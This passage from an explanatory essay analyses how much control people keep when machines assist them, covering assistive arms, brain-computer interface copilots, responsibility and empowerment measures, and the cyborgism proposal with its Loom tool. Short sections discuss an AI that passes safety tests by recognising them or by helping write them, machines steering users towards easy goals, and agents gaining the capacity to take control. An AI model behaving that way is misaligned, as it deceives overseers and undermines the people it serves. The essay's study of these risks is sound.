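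BLEEX also cannot distinguish its wearer's push from anyone else's. If a bystander shoves it, it moves just as it would for the wearer, who has to step quickly to keep herself and the machine upright. Kazerooni and colleagues could have had the machine steady itself, for example with a gyroscope, but they thought the wearer would feel unexpected movements and struggle against them, so they preferred to leave balance to her reflexes. In *Positive feedback in powered exoskeletons*, Norris, Marsh and colleagues (2007) likewise say that this whole type of machine saves the wearer energy but relies on her nerves and muscles for stability.

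The wearer of such an amplifier is both controller and regulator, in Ashby's terms. She directs the movement and also does regulating work that she may not notice until it fails. She must also be able to produce a usable force, because the machine has nothing to amplify if she applies none, and it amplifies any tremor. People who cannot move a limb accurately, or at all, need a machine that helps direct the movement as well as power it.

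### Inferring what the person wants

A machine that helps with direction usually has to infer where the person is trying to go from her movements. It starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each, perhaps based on what she has done before. It also needs a model of how people behave, such as the assumption that someone who wants an object mostly moves towards it. Each movement then raises the probability of the goals it fits and lowers that of the others.

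Suppose a woman controls a robotic arm with a joystick, and there is a cup on each side of the arm. The machine starts 80 per cent sure that she wants the right-hand cup. She wants the left one and pushes left. Each leftward push is twice as likely if she wants the left cup as if she wants the right. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then doubles the odds on the left cup with every push:

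| Pushes to the left | Odds, left to right | Belief in the left cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 to 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 to 4 | 67% |

The machine is undecided after two leftward pushes and yields only after the third. This is correct if she chooses the right-hand cup four times out of five and sometimes pushes the wrong way by accident, because one leftward push is then weak evidence that she wants the left-hand cup.

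The delay depends on how sure the machine was at the start and how clear her signals are. If it had started 95 per cent sure that she wanted the right-hand cup, she would need five pushes. At the original 80 per cent, one push would be enough if it were eight times as likely when she wanted the left cup as when she wanted the right. If her signal were so noisy that each push was only 1.2 times as likely, she would need eight. A person with a weak signal therefore has to push more times than someone with a steady hand to overcome the same expectation.

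The machine also needs a rule for what counts as new evidence. If it reads the joystick fifty times a second and counts every reading as a separate push, its estimate becomes nearly certain within a fraction of a second, even though she has made only one movement, possibly by accident.

The problem is harder if she wants neither cup and is, say, moving the arm aside to see what is behind it. The machine has only two possible goals to choose from, and their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so it will end up assigning a high probability to one of them whatever she does. A designer can add "something else" as a third possibility, but must then decide how a person who wants something else would behave. Her movements are also partly reactions to the machine. If she pushes left only to stop the arm from swinging too far right, a machine that doesn't account for its own effect on the arm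 will treat the push as a sign that she wants to move left.

### Blending the commands

Once it has a guess, the machine can work out its own command and combine it with hers. A simple rule is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a) × person + a × machine

Here u is the command that the motors carry out, and a is the machine's weight, between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the machine contributes nothing, and at a = 1 the person contributes nothing. Let −1 stand for full speed to the left and +1 for full speed to the right. With a = 0.8, a full leftward push against a full rightward command gives:

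u = 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (+1) = +0.6

The arm moves right at 60 per cent of full speed even while she pushes left as hard as she can. If she pushes right just as hard, it moves at full speed. She cannot reverse it while the machine commands full speed towards the right-hand cup. A full push to the left can reverse the arm only if a is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the two commands cancel and the arm stands still.

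Combining this rule with the machine's changing beliefs shows how far the delay sets her back. Suppose that the machine updates its belief at each push before it acts, and that it keeps its old goal when the odds are even. The first two pushes each move the arm 0.6 units to the right. At the third push the machine switches goals, so both commands point left and the arm moves one unit left. It is still 0.2 units to the right of where it started, so she makes no net progress towards her cup until the fourth push.

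A better rule increases the machine's weight, a, with its confidence. For example, a could rise linearly from 0 when the two cups are equally likely to 1 when one cup is certain. After her first push, the machine gives the right-hand cup a probability of 67 per cent, so a is about 0.33. The blended command is then 0.67 × (−1) + 0.33 × (+1), or about −0.33, and the arm moves left straight away. The machine still favours the wrong cup as strongly as before, but its estimate has less influence on the arm.

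This rule has its own weaknesses. The machine helps least when its confidence is low, and its confidence may be low because the person's signals are poor, which is when she most needs help. The rule also gives no protection when the machine's confidence is high but it is wrong. At 99 per cent confidence, the machine's input has a weight of 0.98, so the person's attempts to correct it have little effect.

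Unlike a drill, an arm under shared control may also keep going when the person lets go. If the woman releases the joystick, her command becomes 0, but with a = 0.8 the machine still moves the arm to the right-hand cup at 80 per cent of full speed. She is now on the loop, although no setting has changed. A designer can prevent this by letting the machine act only while she is pushing, so that it can redirect her movement but not start one. This protects someone who can reliably hold still, but it is less useful to someone whose hand shakes or whose brain signals never fall to zero.

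A measure of control, such as those based on entropy, has to consider how far the result depends on what the person does. The weight 1 − a, which is 20 per cent for the woman, describes only how the software combines two numbers. If the machine's command always matched hers, she would lose nothing by having so little weight, but if it always opposed hers, she would never choose the direction.

### A copilot for brain signals

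Noisy signals are normal for a brain–computer interface worn on the head. Such devices usually record the brain's electrical activity at the scalp as an electroencephalogram (EEG). In their review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) explain that the skull and other tissue blur and weaken the signal, which also varies with tiredness and attention. In one dataset they cite, 53.7 per cent of people could not effectively control an interface by imagining movements.

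The people who need such a device may also have the weakest signals. Wang and colleagues describe a robotic glove for stroke rehabilitation that combined imagined movement with the brain's response to flickering lights. It classified the signals of 12 healthy people correctly about 96 per cent of the time, but those of nine stroke patients only 63 per cent of the time. A machine that weights evidence by its reliability will therefore rely more on its own predictions with patients than with healthy volunteers.

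Implanted electrodes pick up clearer signals, and some people hope they will also lead to safer AI. But surgery is risky and expensive, and more than two decades after the first demonstrations, the implants are still used only in small pilot trials, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). The announcement describes how a team under the engineer Jonathan Kao at the University of California, Los Angeles, instead kept the EEG cap and added an AI "copilot" to make up for the poor signal. The team published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

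A decoder translates the EEG into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm, while the copilot, which does not track the user's eyes, estimates what the user is trying to do. It uses the decoder's current output, information about the surroundings (such as video of the robotic arm), the dynamics of the task, and the history of the user's control, as one of the researchers explains in University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*.

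Four people took part, three without motor impairments and one who was paralysed from the waist down. In the first task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the second they used the robotic arm to move four blocks on a table to set positions. UCLA Samueli reports that all four were significantly faster at both tasks with the copilot. The paralysed participant took about six and a half minutes to complete the arm task with the copilot, and could not complete it unaided. The University of Illinois reports that the copilot improved this participant's performance on the cursor task nearly fourfold.

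The paralysed participant moved all the blocks with the copilot and failed the task without it. Four people are too few to estimate how large the benefit would be for others, and only one belonged to the group the team wants to develop the device for. But performance improved in both tasks and for every participant, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The completion times don't show whether the participant or the copilot did the steering. The copilot might have smoothed a path that the participant was already choosing, or it might have picked a likely block and carried it most of the way while the EEG contributed little. Either would shorten the time. To distinguish between them, researchers could run the copilot on scrambled brain signals or on signals recorded from someone else. If it still put most of the blocks in the right places, the participant's signals could not have been contributing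 much. Researchers could also ask participants to change their target halfway through a movement and measure how long the arm took to follow.

A person who does little of the steering may still have much of the control, as Ashby's example of the plumber showed. Picking one of eight targets takes three bits. If a participant can reliably communicate those three bits, and can change them when she changes her mind, she may be happy to leave the whole path to the machine. Kao describes the aim as letting people with movement disorders "regain some independence for everyday tasks", and someone who wants a drink probably cares more about getting the right cup than about steering the arm.

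But a kitchen contains many more possible goals than a table with four blocks, and the copilot's list will omit some of them. The researchers set the tasks in the experiment, so the participants had the kinds of goals the copilot was built to handle. At home, a user may want to push a plate away or reach for something the camera cannot see. The copilot's predictions would then work against her, and she would have only a noisy signal to overrule it.

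### The feeling of being in control

Researchers could also ask users whether they felt in control. Psychologists call this feeling of causing what happens through one's own actions the sense of agency. It is a less reliable guide to who is actually steering, but it still matters because a person may reject an arm that works well if it feels as though someone else is moving it.

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), people used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. In one condition the computer acted on every key press. In the other it ignored presses that would have sent the dot the wrong way, so people did better at the task although many of their commands had no effect. They reported a stronger sense of agency with this help, apparently because they judged their control partly by how well they did.

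The computer in that experiment had the dot's correct destination and only blocked mistakes, whereas a copilot has to infer the goal and adds movements of its own, so the result may not apply to every assisted arm. But it does suggest why good assistance could hide a loss of control. If the woman with the joystick wants the right-hand cup, the arm moves smoothly to it at full speed, and she has good reason to feel that she is directing it. Yet the same settings would carry the arm to the right against her strongest push, and she would discover this only when she wanted the left-hand cup.

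## How can one measure the person's share of control?

When a person and a machine act together, some researchers measure the person's control by how much of the outcome the machine's outputs do not determine. Others count the different outcomes the person could bring about, or compare the pair's performance with what each partner achieves alone. They use these measures because neither the weights the software uses to blend the two partners' inputs nor the person's own feeling of control shows how much control she has.

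### What the machine leaves undecided

Suppose a machine advises a loan officer to approve or refuse each application, and an observer who sees only the advice tries to guess her decisions. If the advice always gives the decision away, she seems to add nothing. The harder her decisions are to guess, the more she must be adding. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turned this idea into a measure of the person's causal responsibility:

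responsibility = H(Z | all the machine's variables) / H(Z)

Z is the final action, and H(Z) is its entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows everything the machine measured, inferred and chose. The score is 0 if the machine's variables completely determine the action, and 1 if the action is statistically independent of them. When the machine only recommends Y and the person makes the final choice X, the formula reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X).

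Say the machine recommends approval and refusal equally often, and the officer follows each kind of advice 95 per cent of the time. Her decisions then also split evenly, so H(X) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is:

H(X | Y) = −0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

Her responsibility is therefore 29 per cent, although she departs from the advice in only 5 per cent of cases. The score is higher because the observer can never rule out that a given case is one of the exceptions.

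The formula does not depend on why an officer departs from the machine's advice. Suppose the machine is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. One officer overrules it in exactly those cases, so all her decisions are right. Another always means to agree but clicks the wrong button at random in one case out of twenty, so 90.5 per cent of his decisions are right, compared with 95 per cent for the machine alone. Both officers score 29 per cent, because Douer and Meyer's model assumes no noise inside the system and attributes all the remaining uncertainty to the person.

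The score can also be too low. If an officer never looks at the machine's advice, the machine has no influence on her. But if she and the machine are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree in 82 per cent of cases, and her score is only 68 per cent. Douer and Meyer intended to measure the person's unique contribution, which excludes anything the machine's output could have predicted. That is reasonable to measure, but it doesn't show who made the decision.

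Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who has the final say. They described the machine and the operator by their sensitivity, meaning how well each can tell targets from non-targets. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator and is set to the same priorities, a rational operator mostly follows it, and her responsibility drops below 20 per cent. Because the model ignores time, her score is the same whether the weapon waits for her approval (Baum and Laux's gate) or fires unless she stops it (their switch).

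A larger share of control isn't always better for the person. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to sort factory items into intact and defective by the length of a rectangle on a screen. A red or green light showed each student how a machine had classified the item. When the machine was accurate, students who could barely tell the lengths apart would have done best with 12 per cent responsibility. They averaged 46 per cent, apparently because they overrated their own judgement, and they distinguished intact from defective items less well than the machine would have done alone.

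A high score may even mean that the machine is set to someone else's priorities. Douer and Meyer calculated what would happen if the accurate machine were set to avoid passing defective items so strictly that it also flagged 65 per cent of the intact ones. The same weak judges would then do best to rely on it much less, which would raise their responsibility from 12 to 73 per cent.

Entropy describes long runs of cases, so it can't settle who was responsible for one bad decision. For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, proposed two other measures. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person and how much from the machine. The other rates how reasonable her action was:

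reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action)

U is the benefit the officer could expect from an action, given what she knew at the time. The best action scores 1, and an action two units worse scores about 0.14. An officer who overrules the machine because of a document it didn't have would score well, while one who clicks the wrong button would not. The score therefore partly separates considered disagreement from slips. But it depends on the scale chosen for U, since doubling every value turns 0.14 into 0.02, and the investigator has to know what the officer was trying to achieve.

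### Counting what the person could do

Empowerment measures what a person could do, whatever she actually does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the standard definition:

empowerment = max I(actions; later state | present state)

I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is taken over every way the person might choose her actions, so her habits and goals don't affect it. If the result of each action is certain, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results. A remote control with four buttons gives its user 2 bits of empowerment if each button starts a different film, and 0 bits if they all start the same one.

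This number appeals to designers because an assistant can try to raise it without knowing what the person wants. *AvE* (2020) describes an early assistant of this kind, which estimated a person's empowerment from random trial runs. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the person's actual actions and later states while she works with the assistant. Those states may be many steps away, so the assistant can act now to give her more influence in future.

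Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to a programming assistant. When a programmer's next few words are easy to predict, an observer learns almost nothing new about the finished program from seeing her type them, so the programmer has little influence at that moment. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where she has a decision to make.

To create training examples, Ellis and colleagues cut programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of each word or fragment that followed. They kept the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a cut-off, which was one in sixteen (about 0.06) in the version they tried on people. If the next four fragments have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.05, the combined probability is 0.65 after three and 0.03 after four, so the example ends after three.

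Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which. Seventy-eight per cent said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 per cent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. The trained assistant evidently got in the way less. But Ellis and colleagues did not measure whether the participants had more influence over the finished program, and all the tasks were competitive programming problems.

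The method also uses unpredictability as a rough substitute for influence, but unpredictability sets only an upper limit on how much a choice can matter. A variable name, for example, may be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does, yet the assistant would stop and leave the choice to the programmer. A language model also wrote the programs in the training set, so the assistant learned what is predictable in a model's code, which may differ from what is predictable in a person's.

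### More options, fewer goals

A person can have many options and still be unable to get what she wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this with a small example. A person has three moves and four possible goals, and a robot decides which of two control panels she gets. The first panel has seven working switches, but none of them brings her closer to any goal. At each move she can flip one switch or do nothing, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. On the second panel the switches are dead, but she can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three moves, or reach none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment, measured here in bits, will therefore give her the first panel, even though she can't reach any of her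 goals with it.

The authors disclose that the AI system Claude did the derivations and drafted the text, but anyone can check this example by hand. The robotic arm with two cups is a milder case. With the machine's weight fixed at 0.8, the woman's full push to the left only slows the arm's movement to the right. An observer can still tell a left push from a right push by the arm's speed, so she has one bit of empowerment, the same as if she could choose the direction.

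A designer might try to repair the measure by counting only influence that relates to the person's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define "goal revelation" as the mutual information between her goal and what happens. Suppose she has two possible goals, and her panel achieves the one she pursues 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. The result carries 0.9 bits of information about her goal. If someone swaps the wires, so that pursuing either goal produces the other, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but her success rate falls from 90 per cent to zero. Douer and Meyer's score has the same weakness, since swapping the wires behind "approve" and "refuse" would leave every entropy unchanged.

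Even without useless switches or crossed wires, the measures often conflict. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal. The situation with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation only 57.8 per cent of the time. Raising one person's empowerment may also reduce someone else's. In a preprint that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite, an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of the environments tested.

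### Comparing the pair with each partner

Other measures start from performance. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, want to distinguish a pair that amplifies a person's thinking from one in which she increasingly hands it over. They begin with three scores on the same task: Q_H for the person alone, Q_A for the machine alone and Q_HA for the pair. From these they calculate:

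amplification index = (Q_HA − the better of Q_H and Q_A) / the better of Q_H and Q_A

dependency ratio = Q_A / Q_HA

human reliance index = 1 − dependency ratio

In their invented example, an engineer diagnoses 70 per cent of faults correctly, the machine 80 per cent and the pair 92 per cent. The amplification index is 0.12 / 0.80 = 0.15, so the pair correctly diagnoses 15 per cent more faults than the machine alone. The dependency ratio is 0.87 and the human reliance index is 0.13.

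The amplification index is a fair measure of whether working together helps. The other two indices are less informative than their names suggest, because they compare test scores without tracking who made each decision. If the engineer ignored the machine and made every diagnosis herself, the pair would score 70 per cent. The dependency ratio would be 0.80 / 0.70 = 1.14 and the human reliance index would be −0.14, even though she made every decision. Di Santi and Florida accept that negative values show only that the pair does worse than the machine alone.

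Their fourth quantity is the human cognitive drift rate. It tracks the person's unaided performance over time:

drift rate = (later Q_H − earlier Q_H) / time between the tests

If the engineer's unaided score falls from 70 to 64 per cent in six months, her drift rate is minus one percentage point a month. This may be a warning sign that she is losing the ability to judge the machine's work, though the drift rate doesn't measure her control at any one moment.

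Di Santi and Florida have calculated the four quantities only in a simulation of 1,000 artificial problem-solvers, not on data from people. They set the solvers' learning rate almost 50 times higher without AI than with it, so the simulation can't show that relying on AI erodes real skills, and they don't claim that it does. The amplification index never rose above zero until they added a term that let human skill contribute directly to the pair's result. Other researchers have often compared real human–AI pairs with each partner working alone, and a meta-analysis that Di Santi and Florida cite found that the pairs often fail to beat the better partner.

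The drift rate did not work well even in the simulation. In the configuration for which Di Santi and Florida report every mode of use, it was close to zero for full delegation, mixed use and almost no use of AI, and the differences were far smaller than the random variation between runs. They took their measurements at the end, when very little skill remained under full delegation, so the rate there was probably near zero because there was little left to lose. Anyone using it on real workers would need to start testing before the machine arrives and report the level of skill as well as its rate of change.

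### Changing the goal

A more direct test of control is to change what the person wants and see whether the outcome changes too. Ordinary success rates can be high even when the person has no control. Suppose the woman with the robotic arm wants the right-hand cup four times out of five. A machine that ignored her joystick and always fetched that cup would succeed 80 per cent of the time. If an experimenter chose the cup by tossing a coin and told only her, success would fall to 50 per cent. Separate success rates for each cup would reveal the fault, since the arm would always succeed with the right-hand cup and never with the left.

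The experimenter has to keep the goal from the machine, or it could succeed without any signal from her. He also needs to know how often she would succeed by chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a formula that compares the two rates, where p is the success rate and q is the rate at which results satisfy a goal by accident:

bits revealed about her goal ≥ p × log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

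If a cursor always ends up on one of eight targets, q is one in eight. If it reaches the assigned target 90 per cent of the time, the outcomes provide at least 2.25 of the 3 bits needed to identify the person's goal. The formula also gives a small positive value, 0.19 bits, if the cursor never reaches the right target, because consistent failure is informative. The success rate must therefore be above chance before the number of bits counts as evidence that the machine follows the person's intention.

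The experimenter should make some of the changes halfway through a task, and also record how long the machine takes to follow and what irreversible actions it takes before it does. The goals should include some that the designers did not plan for, because a score from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' formula applies only to the goals tested.

If the outcome doesn't follow the new goal, the fault may lie in the person's signal or in the machine's response to it. Repeating the test without assistance would help tell these apart. If she can redirect the arm without assistance but not with it, the assistance is overriding her. If she can't redirect it either way, her signal may be too weak.

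A taxi passenger passes the changed-goal test when she gives the driver a new address, even though she never touches the wheel. An autonomous machine that promptly adopted each new goal would also pass. The test therefore measures control in Ashby's sense, not regulation. An experimenter would have to observe what happens when she stops giving input to find out whether she also makes the choices along the way.

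Outside the laboratory, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest estimating the same two rates from records of everyday use, if someone can establish which goal each user was pursuing. They warn against using the result to train the machine, because rewarding a system for its score on a measure makes the measure unreliable. A machine rewarded whenever the outcome matched the user's goal could do just as well by steering her towards goals that are easy for it to achieve.

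## Can language models extend a person's thinking without becoming agents?

If developers reward a machine for matching a person's goals, it may learn to influence those goals, so some researchers have looked for a machine without goals. In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous writer janus thought that some language models already came close. They wanted to speed up alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand more and more of this research to AI systems while people supervised. Kees and janus feared that building systems capable of doing the research would hasten the danger it was supposed to prevent.

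Cyborgism is a proposal for a cyborg joined by software, in which a person works with a language model so closely that it becomes part of her thinking, but she does all the steering. Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI safety company, coined the name.

### What a base model does

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

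In the main stage of training, developers run the model on a large part of the public internet and adjust it to predict each next token better. The penalty for each prediction is:

penalty = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and one eighth gives a loss of 3 bits. The text already exists, so the model cannot reduce its loss by pushing the text towards a particular ending. It may calculate what is likely to come several sentences later, but only because that improves its predictions.

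A model with only this training is a base model. ukc10014, Jozdien and Kees (2023) point out in *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a beginner's guide to cyborgism, that nobody has trained it to be helpful. If a user types a question, the model may continue with more questions, because many documents contain lists of them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have had further training, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model towards answers that people rate highly.

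Kees and janus call a base model a simulator. It can continue a physicist's lecture or a detective's confession in the appropriate style, but in their view it has no aims of its own.

### The argument

The argument for cyborgism starts from four things that base models do badly. They don't keep to a goal, because a small change in the text can send the output in quite a different direction. They lose track of long documents, partly because they can process only a limited amount of text at once (2,048 tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that janus used). They have no information about their present situation, not even the date, unless it appears in the text. Their errors also compound, because after one wrong answer the text looks like the work of someone who gets things wrong, which makes another wrong answer more likely.

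A developer who wants an automated research assistant will try to train these faults away, but Kees and janus think this would supply the missing pieces of a dangerous agent. An AI that keeps to a goal, follows a long plan, has accurate information about its situation and works reliably has most of what it would need to take control from people. They say the same of an AI that only answers questions, because the best answers also require it to break a problem down, stay on the subject and get the facts right. They also argue that the assistant is useful only for narrow tasks until developers supply the missing pieces, and that a dangerous agent may be very close once they do, which would leave researchers little time to benefit safely.

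A person who steers a language model can supply what it lacks. She knows what she is trying to find out, remembers last week's work and can usually recognise nonsense. The model's faults may even help her, because its unpredictability produces ideas she would not have had, and it can drop a line of thought as soon as she deletes the text. She can also read twenty answers and keep one, so she cares mainly about the quality of the best answer and has less reason to worry about the worst ones than a company selling a chatbot does.

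Kees and janus conclude that human preferences can coordinate all of the joint work, so that "the human is the only one steering". In their view, an agent gets its power from many small pushes in the same direction. A base model's contributions have a lot of structure but no common direction, and the person's choices give them one.

The absence of training towards goals is not enough to support this conclusion, because a base model can also imitate people who have goals. *The Compleat Cybornaut* grants that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could state intentions and make plans, though they tended not to follow through on them over long interactions. Some of the safety therefore came from the models' poor coherence, which was likely to improve as models got better at predicting text.

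### A session with Loom

janus built a program called Loom, which shows a model's possible continuations as a branching tree. Suppose a researcher wants to think about how a dishonest AI might pass a safety test. Base models respond poorly to bare instructions, so she starts a document in which people might discuss the question. She types the opening of some committee minutes, in which a Dr Osei asks how such a system could pass every test, and requests four continuations of about forty words each.

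In the first continuation, the committee moves on to parking. In the second, Dr Osei repeats her question. In the third, an engineer suggests that the system behaves well only when it recognises a test. In the fourth, he remarks that the staff wrote the tests with the system's help. The researcher prunes the first two, which add no ideas. She had not thought about who wrote the tests, so she continues from the fourth and leaves the third for later.

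Of the next four continuations, one cites a study that doesn't exist and another has the doors lock by themselves. She prunes both. In a better one, the committee asks how to write tests without the system's help, so she types "Dr Osei objected that" and generates again. She can later return to the idea about recognising a test and start a new branch from it. The minutes are fiction, but they may give her two questions worth investigating.

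She has written very little of this text, and most of her influence comes from selection, in Ashby's sense. How much she can achieve this way depends on how often the model produces something she wants. If a fraction p of all continuations would suit her and she generates N of them, then:

chance that at least one suits her = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If one in ten continuations is acceptable, a user who generates four has a 34 per cent chance of seeing at least one that is, and generating twenty raises the chance to 88 per cent. If only one in a hundred is acceptable, generating a hundred gives her a 63 per cent chance.

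Her choices also change p. The model continues from the text she keeps, so if she keeps choosing careful engineers, the minutes become a document about careful engineers and the model generates more of them. janus described being able to steer the text anywhere "without having to write a word". In the testimony that closes *Cyborgism*, janus reports generating between a few and about a hundred completions at a time, and usually branching again within a paragraph. The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest single branch to about 300.

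Some places in a text are better for branching than others. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes a rule for finding them in an early interface of this kind. The software collects different next tokens, for example from the most likely downwards, until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 80 per cent, it makes only one branch after "the United" if "States" has a probability of 85 per cent. After "she opened the", the candidates might be "door" at 35 per cent, "letter" at 25, "box" at 15 and "window" at 10, so it makes four branches. The programming assistant that Ellis and colleagues later trained used a similar signal to determine when to stop writing and leave the choice to the programmer.

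Frequent choices take attention and cost money. *The Compleat Cybornaut* explains that the model had to process the whole text again for each request. Adding 500 tokens to a 1,000-token text in one request meant processing 1,000 tokens of input, while adding them in ten steps of 50 meant processing 12,250, not counting any alternative continuations. The guide suggests generating five to ten continuations near the start, where variety matters most, and only one or two later on.

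A writer who clicks on whichever of a model's continuations looks best is still in the loop, but she may have stopped deciding what the story is about. Five people tested Reynolds and McDonell's interface and, with GPT-3, wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages. Three reported a creative freedom they had not previously imagined. But Reynolds and McDonell also found that design flaws could easily damage the writer's feeling that the work was hers. When generating text was easy and editing it was hard, users became passive and relied almost entirely on the model's output. In response, Reynolds and McDonell made it easier to edit and move text, keep separate notes and join branches. Five enthusiastic testers are not enough to show how well these changes worked.

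### How the proposal could fail

Kees and janus thought the method might not help enough, and they admitted that much of their evidence was anecdotal. janus had used GPT-3 intensively for only about six months and said it had not massively helped alignment research directly. The benefits were mostly indirect. For example, janus says this experience led to a 2020 explanation of why models do better when they write out their reasoning step by step, about two years before the technique became widely known.

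*The Compleat Cybornaut* suggests that language models are harder to use for research than for fiction. An odd turn in a story may pass for the author's intention, but a single false claim in a scientific paper can lead the model to continue in the manner of a bad paper. The guide says technical alignment research has the same problem. It predicted that the models of 2023 would help with reviewing literature and writing up results, but would not produce sound new theories. Users also have to know the subject well enough to notice when the model makes things up, so the people who most need help are the least able to steer it. One reader of *Cyborgism* doubted that research would speed up by even 50 per cent, because the person would remain the bottleneck.

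Kees and janus also worried that making the system more useful would gradually turn it into an agent. They illustrate this with someone trying to make a missile more accurate. He can improve its shape and his aim, but he can't predict the wind, which limits its accuracy. He gets past this limit by installing a computer that corrects the missile's course in flight. He still chooses the target, and the change may seem small, but the missile now does part of the goal-directed work. If he keeps making changes like this, he ends up with an agent without having set out to build one.

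The same could happen with Loom, which records the continuations a person keeps and rejects. A developcould train a second model on that record to predict her choices, then let it choose when its predictions were confident enough. This would save her hours of reading, but the system would have learned to do the steering. Kees and janus warn that automating people's choices in this way will always be tempting. Their own proposal creates that temptation, since janus recommends training custom models on users' interaction data and feedback. Such training could make a model easier for a person to steer, but it could also let the model make her choices for her.

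They worried most that the tools would help everyone else who builds AI. Alignment research was wordier and more philosophical than work on making AI more capable, which relied more on experiment, so they hoped to find tools that mainly helped alignment. But they expected most tools to help both. They considered avoiding public demonstrations, restricting access and, if necessary, abandoning the project. They also recognised that tools that greatly sped up research would be the hardest to keep within one community.

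### Objections and replies

In the discussion below *Cyborgism*, the AI researcher David Scott Krueger objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg she becomes part of. He considered this the most fundamental objection. The reply was that this problem applies to every system with a human in the loop, and that working out how to keep the person fully in control was the whole point of the proposal. Krueger answered that control might lie with the person, the machine part, or something in between, and that only the first seemed safe enough.

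Another reader thought "in between" was the wrong description. He expected a failure to look less like a struggle between person and machine and more like new goals that neither had at the start. He still thought this problem was more tractable than making an autonomous AI safe, because a cyborg with no agent inside it can't rapidly improve itself, and people have long experience of technologies that influence thought. His reply gives a reason to expect slower failures but doesn't supply the missing criterion. Kees and janus had listed a formal account of agency among the work still to do.

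A changed-goal experiment like the one described earlier would provide some evidence. An experimenter could secretly assign each writer a conclusion to reach, let her steer only by choosing branches, and ask readers to identify the conclusion from the finished text. If readers did no better than they did with text made from randomly picked branches, the writer's choices would not have been steering the argument.

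According to a sympathetic critic, the claim that only the person steers is false when "stated unconditionally". Selection also happens inside the model, because the model determines which continuations the person is likely to see. If an idea she would have loved appears once in a thousand continuations, generating eight gives her less than a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The critic also noted that characters in the generated text sometimes appear to pursue goals.

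He nevertheless expected cyborgism to strengthen human agency for at least a decade, partly because base models don't plan ahead and partly because they have absorbed human values from what people wrote. The lack of planning addresses the worry that a model might scheme towards an end, but not that it might lean consistently in one direction. Kees and janus had said that alignment researchers could do without the training that companies use to prevent offensive output. A further comment pointed out that a model that writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" has a mistaken picture of the world, which matters in research as well as in public relations. A model can keep offering ideas based on such a picture without having a goal. A researcher who rejects the ones she notices still can't choose from ideas the model never offers.

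People who had already tried this way of working reported psychological risks. A reader called Flipnash had kept branches of generated text in a version-control program and reached a state with no barrier between his own thoughts and the text. He warned that generated characters could then say hurtful things, that the model would continue negative thinking, and that lost sleep made it all worse.

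janus recognised the state and had even designed interfaces to bring it about. But seeing several continuations at once also offered some protection, because each statement looked like one arbitrary possibility among many. janus thought that only psychologically resilient people should become cyborgs, expected most of those who wanted to make progress on alignment to avoid mere escapism, and admitted to still being affected by generated text that felt true. These are a few people's accounts of themselves, so they show that the risk exists but not how common it is. They also reveal a conflict within the proposal. The closer the model comes to feeling like part of a person's own mind, the harder it may be for her to treat its output as something to accept or reject.

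### Pantheon and other interfaces

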